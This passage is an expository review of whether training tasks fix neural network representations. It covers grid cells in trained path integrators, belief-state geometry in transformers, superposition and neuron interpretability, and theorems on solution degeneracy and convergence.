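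Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on three kinds of network. All three learned square grids from broad place cells, irregular patterns from centre-surround place cells, and hexagonal grids when their activity also had to be non-negative. One of the three learned hexagonal grids even though it received place-cell activity directly as input and never path integrated, so the objective that produced them was encoding place cells. In the 2019 paper, they note that the patterns depend "sensitively" on the shape of the place cells' fields. They also warn against reading too much into the ratio of about 1.4 between successive grid spacings in their simulations, which resembles the ratio in rodents. In the model, the ratio comes from using a square box, which produces a factor of √2.

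### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, measured how often networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the units' response function, the method of adjusting weights and the format in which the network had to report its position. They counted a network as having learned to path integrate if its average error was below 10 centimetres in a box 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but fewer than 10 percent of those had possible grid cells.

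This percentage depends on which settings the experimenters included, and they concentrated on settings that had worked in earlier papers. The results for each training target are more informative. Networks trained to report x and y coordinates, a distance and an angle, or the activity of place cells with Gaussian fields did not develop grid cells. Grid cells appeared when the target was a difference of softmaxes, a centre-surround field in which the centre and the surround are each scaled to sum to one across all the place cells.

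Small departures from this target usually removed the grids:

- **The shape of the field.** The earlier papers described a plain difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used the softmax version. Networks trained on the plain version learned no grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried other heights, within the range where the pattern-formation theory predicts lattices. Only one of 1,086 runs did as well as the softmax target, and two runs with the same settings but different random starting points did not.
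- **The width of the field.** A width of 12 centimetres worked well, while 11 and 13 centimetres produced grids much less often.
- **The variety of fields.** Real place cells differ in size, and many have several fields. Networks with targets of this kind path integrated just as accurately and had no grid cells.

Even the successful networks lacked important features of the brain's grid system. They learned a single module, and its spacing increased with the width chosen for the place cells. This is expected under the pattern-formation theory, because doubling every length in the target doubles the favoured wavelength. The spacing was therefore an input to the model and could not count as a prediction. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete says that networks with less specific targets usually form no grid cells "even though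 they still solve the path integration task".

### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher and several colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to their critics, the group took the study as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the pattern-formation theory already covered its results. The group also disputed two findings. They argued that Gaussian place cells could produce lattices with the right settings, and released code to show this. They said that networks with 4,096 hidden units, four times as many as the critics had used, formed grids at all widths between 11 and 13 centimetres.

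The group's 2023 paper argues that any network that must efficiently generate fairly narrow centre-surround place cells, with little total activity and no negative firing, "will have a tendency to develop hexagonal grid maps". It also reports further evidence that such networks resemble the brain. A small penalty on the weights helped them path integrate beyond the walls of the training arena. Their stable activity patterns formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), as in the attractor models and in recordings from real grid cells. They also fitted neural recordings better than hand-designed models did.

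In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that their complaint was that researchers had picked an implausible target that produces grids and then presented the grids as a natural result of path integration. They said they had never objected to fine-tuning itself, since every network needs some tuning. They described the pattern-formation theory as a theory about the waves in the target, not about path integration.

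The critics also retested the disputed results. The released code did produce lattices from Gaussian place cells, but they were square, and the code used a more elaborate architecture with 50 percent dropout. The lattices vanished when the critics removed the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the method of adjusting the weights, and the network could path integrate well without those settings. With 4,096 units and a broader range of place cell widths, from 8 to 20 centimetres, the grids were again highly sensitive to width. Non-negative networks learned both square and hexagonal grids, although the theory predicts hexagonal ones.

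The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, and neither now holds that path integration alone is enough to produce grid cells. The 2023 paper's highlights mention only path integration and non-negative firing, which supports the complaint about presentation, but a summary on the same page calls centre-surround outputs essential. Dorrell and Whittington do not regard the model's sensitivity to its settings as fatal, since the brain could use the settings that work. They see a more serious problem in the centre-surround target, because Gaussian curves fit real place cells better. The constraint most responsible for the model's grid cells therefore has the least biological support.

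Networks of this type predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, but this doesn't settle the dispute either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the best-fitting networks were those whose activity varied along the most independent dimensions, and other groups found the same relation in monkey vision and human hearing. A regression with more varied predictors can fit more data, so a high score may reflect the variety in a network's activity rather than its similarity to the brain.

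### Derivations without a place-cell target

Dorrell and colleagues took a different route in *Actionable Neural Representations*, which drops the place-cell target. They required a code that keeps different positions distinct, uses limited and non-negative activity, and can be updated by the same rule everywhere:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x).

The matrix W may depend on the step but not on the starting position. The pair of activities cos kx and sin kx meets this requirement, because a step of length Δ rotates the pair through an angle kΔ whatever the starting position x. Dorrell and colleagues proved that, with a limited number of neurons, a code that follows this rule must consist of a small number of such waves. Periodicity here follows from the need to update the code, whereas in Sorscher's model it came from the shape of the place cells.

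The number of modules depends on how the objective scores the distinctness of the codes for different positions. A score that is linear in the similarity between two codes rewards the network for further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, which leads to a single module. Dorrell and colleagues also tried a nonlinear score that gives no further credit once two codes are far enough apart. Training then mainly separates positions whose codes are still similar, and several modules become optimal.

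In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several modules of grid cells by training a recurrent network with no position output. The network received the same movements in two different orders. Both orders lead to the same place, so training rewarded the network for ending with the same activity. It also rewarded different activity for different places, changes in activity proportional to distance over short movements, and economical use of the available range of activity. In 2022 the critics had listed ingredients they expected to be sufficient for grid cells, including non-negative activity, path integration, high capacity and resistance to errors. The 2023 result supports much of that proposal. But the researchers knew what they hoped to find when they chose the terms of the objective, so the result is not a clean prediction of grid cells.

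### What the 2026 review explains, and what it doesn't

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the best code for position when three conditions hold together. The code has to support path integration, it has to distinguish positions accurately for a nonlinear decoder, and it has to respect biological limits such as low, non-negative firing rates. They tested the combinations by calculating the best code for a small number of neurons:

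| How the objective scores distinctness | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several grid modules |

The shared lattice of grid cells is worthwhile only because it makes updating simple. Accuracy and economy alone do not favour it, because a grid cell responds identically at every point of its lattice, and the responses of the other cells in its module do not distinguish those points either. Cells with scattered fields avoid this ambiguity. With enough neurons to cover every position, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases, so a theorist who had the right objective but overestimated the number of neurons available would still predict the wrong cells.

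The three conditions account for hexagonal lattices, modules and the existence of several modules, but not for the conjunctive cells. In attractor models, these cells update the network's activity as the animal moves. When it moves north, the conjunctive cells tuned to north shift the bump of activity to the grid cells whose lattices lie one step further north. Recordings suggest that the brain's connections are arranged this way. In models that use a separate matrix for each movement, the matrix performs the whole update, so these models cannot show which cells carry it out.

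Standard recurrent networks do have to carry out path integration with their own units. Two studies found that units with striped activity did this, and that the networks could still path-integrate without their grid units. Chu and colleagues explained this by showing that the networks split movement in the plane into separate one-dimensional problems. The grid units formed in addition, because the training target rewarded them. In the mice, by contrast, path integration got worse when grid cells were disrupted. A model can therefore reproduce the appearance of a representation without its role.

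The theories have had mixed success in predicting facts they were not built to explain. Dorrell and colleagues used theirs to predict that successive modules are rotated by small angles relative to one another, which agrees with measurements. But most of these theories also imply that grid cells' fields should form densely packed lattices in three dimensions. In recordings from animals moving through three-dimensional space, the fields appear scattered irregularly.

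### What a forecaster could have known

Path integration seemed like the right objective, and it is probably part of it. But if researchers had trained networks on path integration before grid cells were discovered, they would most likely have obtained accurate path integrators without grid cells. Once they knew about grid cells, they could search for a training target that produced them, so by the standard of use-novelty, the choice of centre-surround place cells deserves little credit. The step from non-negative firing to hexagons deserves more, because non-negative firing is a plain fact about neurons and leaves the theorist nothing to adjust.

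Schaeffer and colleagues think a task can often reveal which variables a network must represent, such as position, because any good solution needs them. They do not expect the task to reveal how individual units respond, because those responses also depend on energy, the number of neurons, later uses of the code and chance events during learning. Dorrell and Whittington are more hopeful about single units. They point out that four facts about individual cells were enough to rule out many theories, although it took a decade of argument.

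Modellers could choose the target because nobody knows what, if anything, the entorhinal cortex learns to match. A trained AI system's target is on record, so a theorist studying one can't choose it. But networks with the same target can still develop different representations. The three networks with identical targets and settings differed only in their random starting points, and all of them learned the task, but only one developed convincing grid cells. Whether a task and its constraints can ever rule out such variation is partly a mathematical question, and theorists have proved some answers to it.

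## How small networks should store beliefs and features: predictions and tests

A network that predicts sequences has a known objective, unlike the brain's navigation system. It is trained to give a high probability to the next token, which in a language model is a word or a piece of one. If researchers also generate the training sequences themselves, they know the source completely and can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of. After training, they can check whether the network keeps track of the same things, and in what form.

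### What an ideal predictor has to remember

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a symbol, 0 or 1, then stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to the other. It emits 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. An observer sees only the symbols and starts with even odds on the two states.

If the first symbol is 0, the probability of A rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.73. The source may then switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. The observer should expect another 0 with probability 0.64, up from 0.55 at the start.

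The two probabilities, 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B, are the observer's belief state. In general, if bᵢ is the current probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j, the new belief is

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢTᵢₖ(x).

The belief state summarizes everything in the past that helps predict the future. A count of symbols is not enough, because their order matters. The probability of A is 0.40 after 0 then 1, but 0.51 after 1 then 0.

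Belief states can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen 01 knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who has seen 10 can't tell which of the two was the random digit. If it was the 0, another 0 follows, and if it was the 1, a 1 follows. Both observers should give even odds on the next digit. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has a three in four chance of being 1 for the second. A predictor that treated the two pasts alike would therefore give the wrong odds one step later.

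A theorem shows that a recurrent network that predicts the next symbol as well as possible must retain all the information that bears on any later symbol. The theorem does not directly apply to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because a transformer can look back at every earlier token. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesized that transformers represent belief states too.

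### A fractal calculated in advance

With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues chose a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each symbol moves every point of the triangle by its own rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The fractal can be derived from the source alone.

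The team trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from this source. For each position in the sequence, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The team recorded this network's 64-number list at the last layer for every possible input and calculated the ideal belief for the same input. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice of activity that best matched the beliefs, and the slice showed the predicted fractal.

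The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data reproduced it in the other 80 percent. When the team shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression put all the points at the centre of the triangle. The theory deserves a lot of credit by the standard of use-novelty, because the theorists could not adjust the fractal, and a linear regression can rotate, stretch and flatten the activity but can't bend it into a fractal.

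In Mess3, however, beliefs that lie close together also give similar predictions for the next symbol, so a network that stored only its next prediction would produce much the same picture. To separate the two possibilities, the team used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

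In this second network, no single layer contained the full geometry. It appeared only when the team combined the activity of all the layers. The theory allows for this, since a network can discard distinctions that its final prediction doesn't need, but it didn't specify where the network would store the beliefs.

Optimal prediction doesn't determine how a network stores beliefs either. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it solved the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Two networks can therefore predict equally well but store beliefs in formats that no linear map can convert between, which counts against the third premise unless training reliably favours one of them. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the network's activity, so their experiments could not show that the network used the beliefs it carried.

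### What attention does to belief updating

Bayesian updating processes one symbol at a time, computing each belief from the previous one. A single transformer layer can't do this because its attention mechanism reads all earlier positions at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how this constraint changes belief updating.

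Their answer is a sum of separate corrections. It starts from the average probability of each state and adds the change that each earlier symbol would cause if it were the only one observed:

P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | symbol at position s) − P(state)].

In the two-state source, a single 0 raises the probability of A at the next step by 0.18. This effect shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each further step, because the source may have switched. After two 0s, adding the effects gives 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.83, while proper updating gives 0.78. After four 0s, the sum is 1.04, which is not a possible probability, while the correct belief is 0.84, so a later stage of the network has to correct the sum.

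Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After attention, the activity formed a fractal that differed from the belief fractal and closely matched the sum of corrections. The next block, which processes each position separately, warped it into the belief geometry. The attention weights also decayed with distance at the rate the equations implied. The match was best for sources whose symbols were moderately informative and gradually worsened outside that range. The team had not expected the intermediate fractal, so their derivation explained it after the fact rather than predicting it.

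The same equations imply that if a source usually switches states, the effect of a symbol alternates in sign with distance, because evidence that the source is in A now is evidence that it will be in B at the next step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head (a single unit of the mechanism) can't produce this alternation. On such sources, one-head networks represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well. Networks with two heads that pushed in opposite directions solved the problem. In this case, a theorist who knew the source and the architecture could predict that the network needed two heads and how they would divide the work.

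### Tracking several things at once

Most real sequences depend on many hidden variables, and a joint belief about all of them soon requires too many numbers to be manageable. Two sources with three states each have nine joint states, so a joint belief requires eight numbers (the ninth follows because the probabilities add up to 1). If the sources are independent, each joint probability is the product of one probability from each source, so the belief can be factored into two numbers per source, or four in all. For five such sources, the joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers and the factored one needs 10.

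Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a factored or a joint code. They ran five small sources in parallel and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all, so a token's label didn't reveal its parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity, compared with the 10 a factored code would need and the 135 a joint code would need. Each source had roughly its own two-dimensional plane, at right angles to the others. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint code, also learned the factored one.

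The objective did not reward this compactness, and the team trained without a penalty on large weights, so the preference for factoring comes from the architecture or the training process. A theorist who listed only the explicit objective and penalties would have missed this influence, which determines which of two equally predictive codes the network learns. Omissions of this kind count against the first premise.

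Next, the team replaced some of the tokens with random ones. A token that is very surprising for one source is then probably noise, so it should also count for less as evidence about the others. Beliefs about the five sources are no longer independent, so a factored code loses information. At every noise level, the networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded and recovered the lost information. A forecast based on the best possible predictor would therefore be wrong early in training and, for slightly noisy sources, still wrong at the end.

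*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to sources that influence one another. Its two agents are simple random machines, each with a hidden memory. Each agent receives the other's latest output, updates its memory and produces an output, and the transformer sees both outputs. Because everything that passes between the agents is visible, an observer can keep separate beliefs about the two memories without losing information, provided the beliefs start out independent.

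Trained transformers did keep them separate. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Training explains only part of that score, because when the agents swapped roles, probes already reached at least 0.83 on the untrained network. Still, training reduced the remaining error at least fortyfold.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Ehrlich and colleagues changed the activity that encoded the belief about one agent, left the other belief alone, and compared the network's output with that of an ideal predictor given the same altered belief. The edit moved the output about 98 percent of the way from its original value to the ideal predictor's, and partial edits gave predictions in between. They had to fit a map from beliefs to activity to get this result, because the directions their probes had found sometimes tracked the belief but had little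 influence on the output. A probe can therefore read a belief almost perfectly and still identify the wrong direction to edit.

Steering worked less well on two pairs of agents, both of which included a machine that emits a 1 only when it resets. In one pair, the edits closed 74 and 90 percent of the gap between the output and its target. In the other, editing the belief about this machine closed 69 percent, but editing the belief about its partner left the output 41 percent further from the target than it was without an edit. A modified edit, designed to avoid disturbing the other belief, closed only 14 percent. The cause is unknown. Overlap between the two encodings doesn't explain it, since pairs that steered well had similar overlap.

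The theory also implies that a network should need more dimensions when it has less information. Hiding one agent's outputs entangles the beliefs, which raises the number of dimensions an ideal predictor needs from 8 to about 22. In trained networks, the average rose from 16 to about 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. The theory therefore predicted the increase correctly, but not the number of dimensions. The case with hidden outputs is probably closer to ordinary text, which rarely records everything that passes between the people in it.

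Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as a pair of interacting agents. A process may have several such descriptions, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will learn.

### Searching a language model

Nobody can write down the hidden states for natural text. Shai and colleagues (2024) expect the full belief to need more dimensions than a language model has, so the model would have to compress it in some unknown way. Researchers can still look for shapes that beliefs are likely to form.

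Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features, in this case from a set of 16,384. Levinson grouped features that act on similar parts of the activity, then looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, and found thirteen.

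Such a shape can also arise when each feature covers its own region. In that case, the best single feature would predict the next token as well as the position within the shape does. Position predicted better in at least one of two sets of samples for five of the 13 groups, but for none of the three comparison groups, which Levinson assembled from randomly chosen features.

The steering results were weaker. Levinson pushed the activity towards one corner of a shape and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 for the real groups and from 0.15 to 0.36 for the random ones. Only one group scored well on both prediction and steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to third-, first- and second-person text, but the judging model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even without steering.

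Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, mainly because there are no correct beliefs to compare the positions with. The method is imperfect even where the answer is known. On a small transformer trained on five artificial sources, it found all five, but with an average R² of 0.61. The search also tests a much weaker claim than the Mess3 experiment did, because the theory specified where every point should lie for Mess3 but suggested only that some triangles might exist for Gemma.

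Some subjects, such as the calendar, have a known structure even in natural text. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activity for the seven answers lay on a loop in calendar order, as earlier studies had found. The output probabilities formed a matching loop, because after its top answer the model gave most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days. When the team moved the activity along the loop, the answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. Someone who knew only that the days of the week form a cycle could have guessed the loop, but not where in the network it would be or which directions it would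 occupy.

### More features than dimensions

Belief geometry is a theory of what a network should represent. A separate theory concerns how the network fits everything into a limited number of dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that has its own direction in the network's activity.

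The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, which the network compresses into a single number, h. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when it is active and is 0 otherwise. The network then rebuilds both features from h with two output units that can't go below zero and have no bias (a constant added to a unit's input). The loss is the average squared error, summed over the two features.

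One option is to keep x₁ and drop x₂. The network then always reconstructs x₂ as 0. The average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average loss is p/3.

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. The first output is h when h is positive, the second is −h when h is negative, and each is otherwise zero. If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, which happens with probability p², the output for the smaller feature is zero and the output for the larger is too low by the smaller feature's value. The squared error is then twice the square of the smaller value, which averages 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. Over all inputs, the average squared error is p²/3.

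Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever p is below 1, and for features active a tenth of the time it gives a tenth of the loss. This result depends on the output units. If they have a bias, the network can fill in the average value of a dropped feature, which reduces the loss from dropping it to p/3 − p²/4. For features active more than about 57 percent of the time, this is less than the p²/3 loss from sharing, although a bias could also improve the shared code. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on rare features, they found opposite pairs of this kind and, with more features, regular shapes such as pentagons.

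### Are neurons mixed?

Superposition seemed to explain why many neurons are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture,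 with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis and blames most of the apparent mixing of features on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in language models have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a unit that stored two unrelated features in opposite directions, like h in the example above, would count as two poles with one main job each.

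*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the same name, John, in two unrelated contexts, when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

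Even if each neuron represented a single feature, the residual stream could still hold features in superposition. The smaller networks in Shai and colleagues' 2026 experiments had four layers of 480 neurons each, all writing to a stream of 120 dimensions, so the 1,920 neurons could not all write in directions at right angles to one another. Belief geometry is another reason for directions to overlap because, as Shai and colleagues point out, inputs that lead to similar predictions should produce similar activity however many dimensions are available.

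It is also unclear how much simpler clean neurons make a large model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons for each token and switched off the rest. In the one model they tested this way, keeping about 8 percent of the neurons in the pruned parts raised the prediction error by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Someone inspecting the largest model would therefore have far more neurons to examine for each token, even if each one was clear.

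### Beliefs without goals

The most exact of these predictions, such as the Mess3 fractal and the count of ten dimensions, were possible because the researchers had built the data source. They are also predictions about belief states, which describe what is likely. Systems with quite different goals can share the same belief state. In a maze, an agent that seeks red things and one that seeks crosses need the same beliefs about where the objects are. Even if their task requires them to remember those locations, that requirement doesn't determine which object they go to. The agents that Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers learned to track had memories but no goals.

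A writer's goal may be one of the hidden states behind a text. If so, the theory implies that a good predictor will track a belief about that goal. But the theory gives no reason to expect this belief about the writer to steer the network's own behavior.

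## Whether a task and its constraints fix a single representation

The argument's third premise is that near-optimal systems share one representation. The opposite is degeneracy, in which many different internal representations perform the same task equally well. Biologists use the term for structurally different systems that do the same job, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports degeneracy in artificial networks too. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to the same tasks, much as some path integrators developed grid cells and others did not.

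### What a penalty on weights settles

The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies the input x by w₁, and the output multiplies the result by w₂. If the task is to multiply x by 6, any weights with w₁w₂ = 6 work. The hidden activity is x when the weights are 1 and 6, and 6x when they are 6 and 1. Suppose training also penalizes the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is 1 + 36 = 37 for both of these pairs, but 6 + 6 = 12, the lowest possible, when both weights are √6. It is also 12 when both weights are −√6, so the task and penalty together fix the size of the hidden activity but not its sign.

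In a wider network, the weights form two matrices, W₁ and W₂. The hidden activity is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Qh but not the output, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. Q can stretch, shear or rotate the hidden activity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that minimising the squared weights leaves only rotations and reflections.

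Rotations of the hidden activities leave the similarities between inputs unchanged. Suppose two inputs produce the activities (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a pair of hidden units. Multiplying the activities unit by unit and adding the results gives a similarity of 0. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each unit now responds to both inputs, but the similarity is still 0. A shear that turns the original activities into (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises the similarity to 1. The representational similarity matrix contains the similarities for all pairs of inputs. In a linear network with the smallest possible weights, the training data determine this matrix completely.

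Without such a constraint, the similarities between items' hidden activity can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues chose weights that let a linear network place items in a hierarchy perfectly while the hidden activity for those items traced the shape of an elephant. With the smallest weights that solved the task, items close together in the hierarchy tended to have similar activity.

Noise in the weights has the same effect as the penalty, but noise in the input doesn't. In the one-unit network, input noise of variance s² adds 36s² to the average squared error for every choice of weights, because only their product matters. Noise of variance s² in each weight adds (w₁² + w₂²)s² + s⁴ when the input is 1, so weights of √6 and √6 are about a third as sensitive as weights of 1 and 6. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that a linear network that withstands weight noise as well as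 possible must have representational similarities determined by the task. Neither withstanding input noise nor performing well on new data requires this. A forecaster therefore can't infer the representation from good performance, and has to know what training does to the weights.

### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins expect the task itself to determine much of the representation. Their contravariance principle, set out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), is that the harder the task, the fewer ways a given architecture can perform it, and so the more alike any two successful systems should be. Their main evidence is that networks trained only to recognise objects predict the responses of neurons along the primate visual pathway, which would be a strange coincidence if the task did not constrain internal activity. They accept that the principle fails for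 tasks that impose few constraints, where systems may share a solution only because evolution happened to reach it and then kept it.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle on 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on a channel, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and path integration. The team made the tasks harder, mainly by adding channels that the network had to handle at once, and compared 50 networks that started from different random weights. On harder tasks, the networks' activity changed over time in more similar ways, and the networks behaved more consistently on trials longer than any in training. But their weights were less alike, even after the team matched their units as closely as possible.

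Larger networks were more alike in both weights and dynamics, which is encouraging for forecasting large systems. But a separate measure, which compared patterns of activity and ignored how they changed over time, did not follow the same trends, so whether networks converge depended on what the team compared.

Networks can also converge on the same representation because of the training method. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalized each new network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The new networks still learned the tasks, but they stored information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of the stable patterns ordinary networks use. Some also did better in difficult conditions outside the training range. These fairly simple tasks therefore allowed other solutions, and networks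 usually agreed because training finds one kind of solution more easily.

### From matching outputs to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish two kinds of agreement between the layers of two networks. Under weak alignment, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one layer's activity into the other's. Under strong alignment, each unit in one network has its own counterpart in the other and differs from it at most by a scale factor. The theorems show that the two kinds coincide when the task is hard enough, even though strong alignment looks far more demanding.

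The proof uses the bend in a unit's response. In a ReLU, the type of unit used in the four-point network, the bend is where the input crosses zero. Suppose one network has two such units with inputs u and v, so its responses bend along the lines u = 0 and v = 0. In another network, the same two-dimensional activity is rotated by 45 degrees, so the bends lie along the diagonals. The layers are weakly aligned before the ReLU is applied, since a rotation is a linear map, but not afterward, because an affine map can't move a bend to different inputs. If two networks are weakly aligned both at this layer and at the next, their bends must coincide, and so must their units.

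This works only for a unit that the network uses. A ReLU counts as used if the task's inputs drive it across zero and the next layer uses its output. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can reach error ε, and d the number of units in the layer. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the share of matched units is then at least m/d. If the task needs 60 used units in a layer of 100, at least 60 percent of the units have counterparts. The units of a linear network have no bend in their response, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them and doesn't conflict with the freedom to rotate that Braun and colleagues found.

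Another theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer. Each layer's input is a weighted sum of the nonlinear responses in the layer before. If no unit is redundant, a condition Yamins and Nayebi call minimality, two such sums can almost never be equal unless they contain the same responses. The units one layer back must therefore match, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The theorem strengthens an earlier one by Nayebi, which showed only that some invertible map links minimal systems with vanishing regret.

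There are exceptions, such as a group of layers that together leave their input unchanged. Inserting such a group at different depths in two networks would not alter the output. Yamins and Nayebi prove that in minimal networks the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. But training does not pick weights at random from that space, and they leave open whether it tends to produce the exceptions.

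Real networks also agree only approximately, and errors can grow backward through the layers. In the approximate version of the theorem, the largest possible share of mismatched units is proportional to the squared mismatch at the output, multiplied by a factor of L² for each layer in between. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate L for any real architecture. If L were 2 at each of ten layers, the multiplier would be about a million, and the guarantee would be useless unless the outputs were almost identical.

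It is uncertain whether large AI systems meet the assumptions. Yamins and Nayebi answer the objection that such systems have far more weights than they need by pointing out that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not the number of weights. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in practice, because language models are trained on a very broad task and keep improving as they grow. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that some of the added units help but not that most units in a layer are indispensable. Direct evidence would come from retraining networks with narrower layers or removing units until performance falls. The pruning experiments on language models described earlier don't provide it, because they kept a different selection of neurons for each token.

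For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that matching units should appear within the attention and feedforward parts of each layer, but that the theory supports only weak alignment in the residual stream. The belief-state experiments read the residual stream, so even if every assumption held, no one could use the theory to predict which of its coordinates would represent a belief.

### The same picture from different parts

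In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing favourites from sets of 15 as parents of the next generation. A small network generates each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour. Since these are the only inputs, the picture shows everything the network can do, and each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

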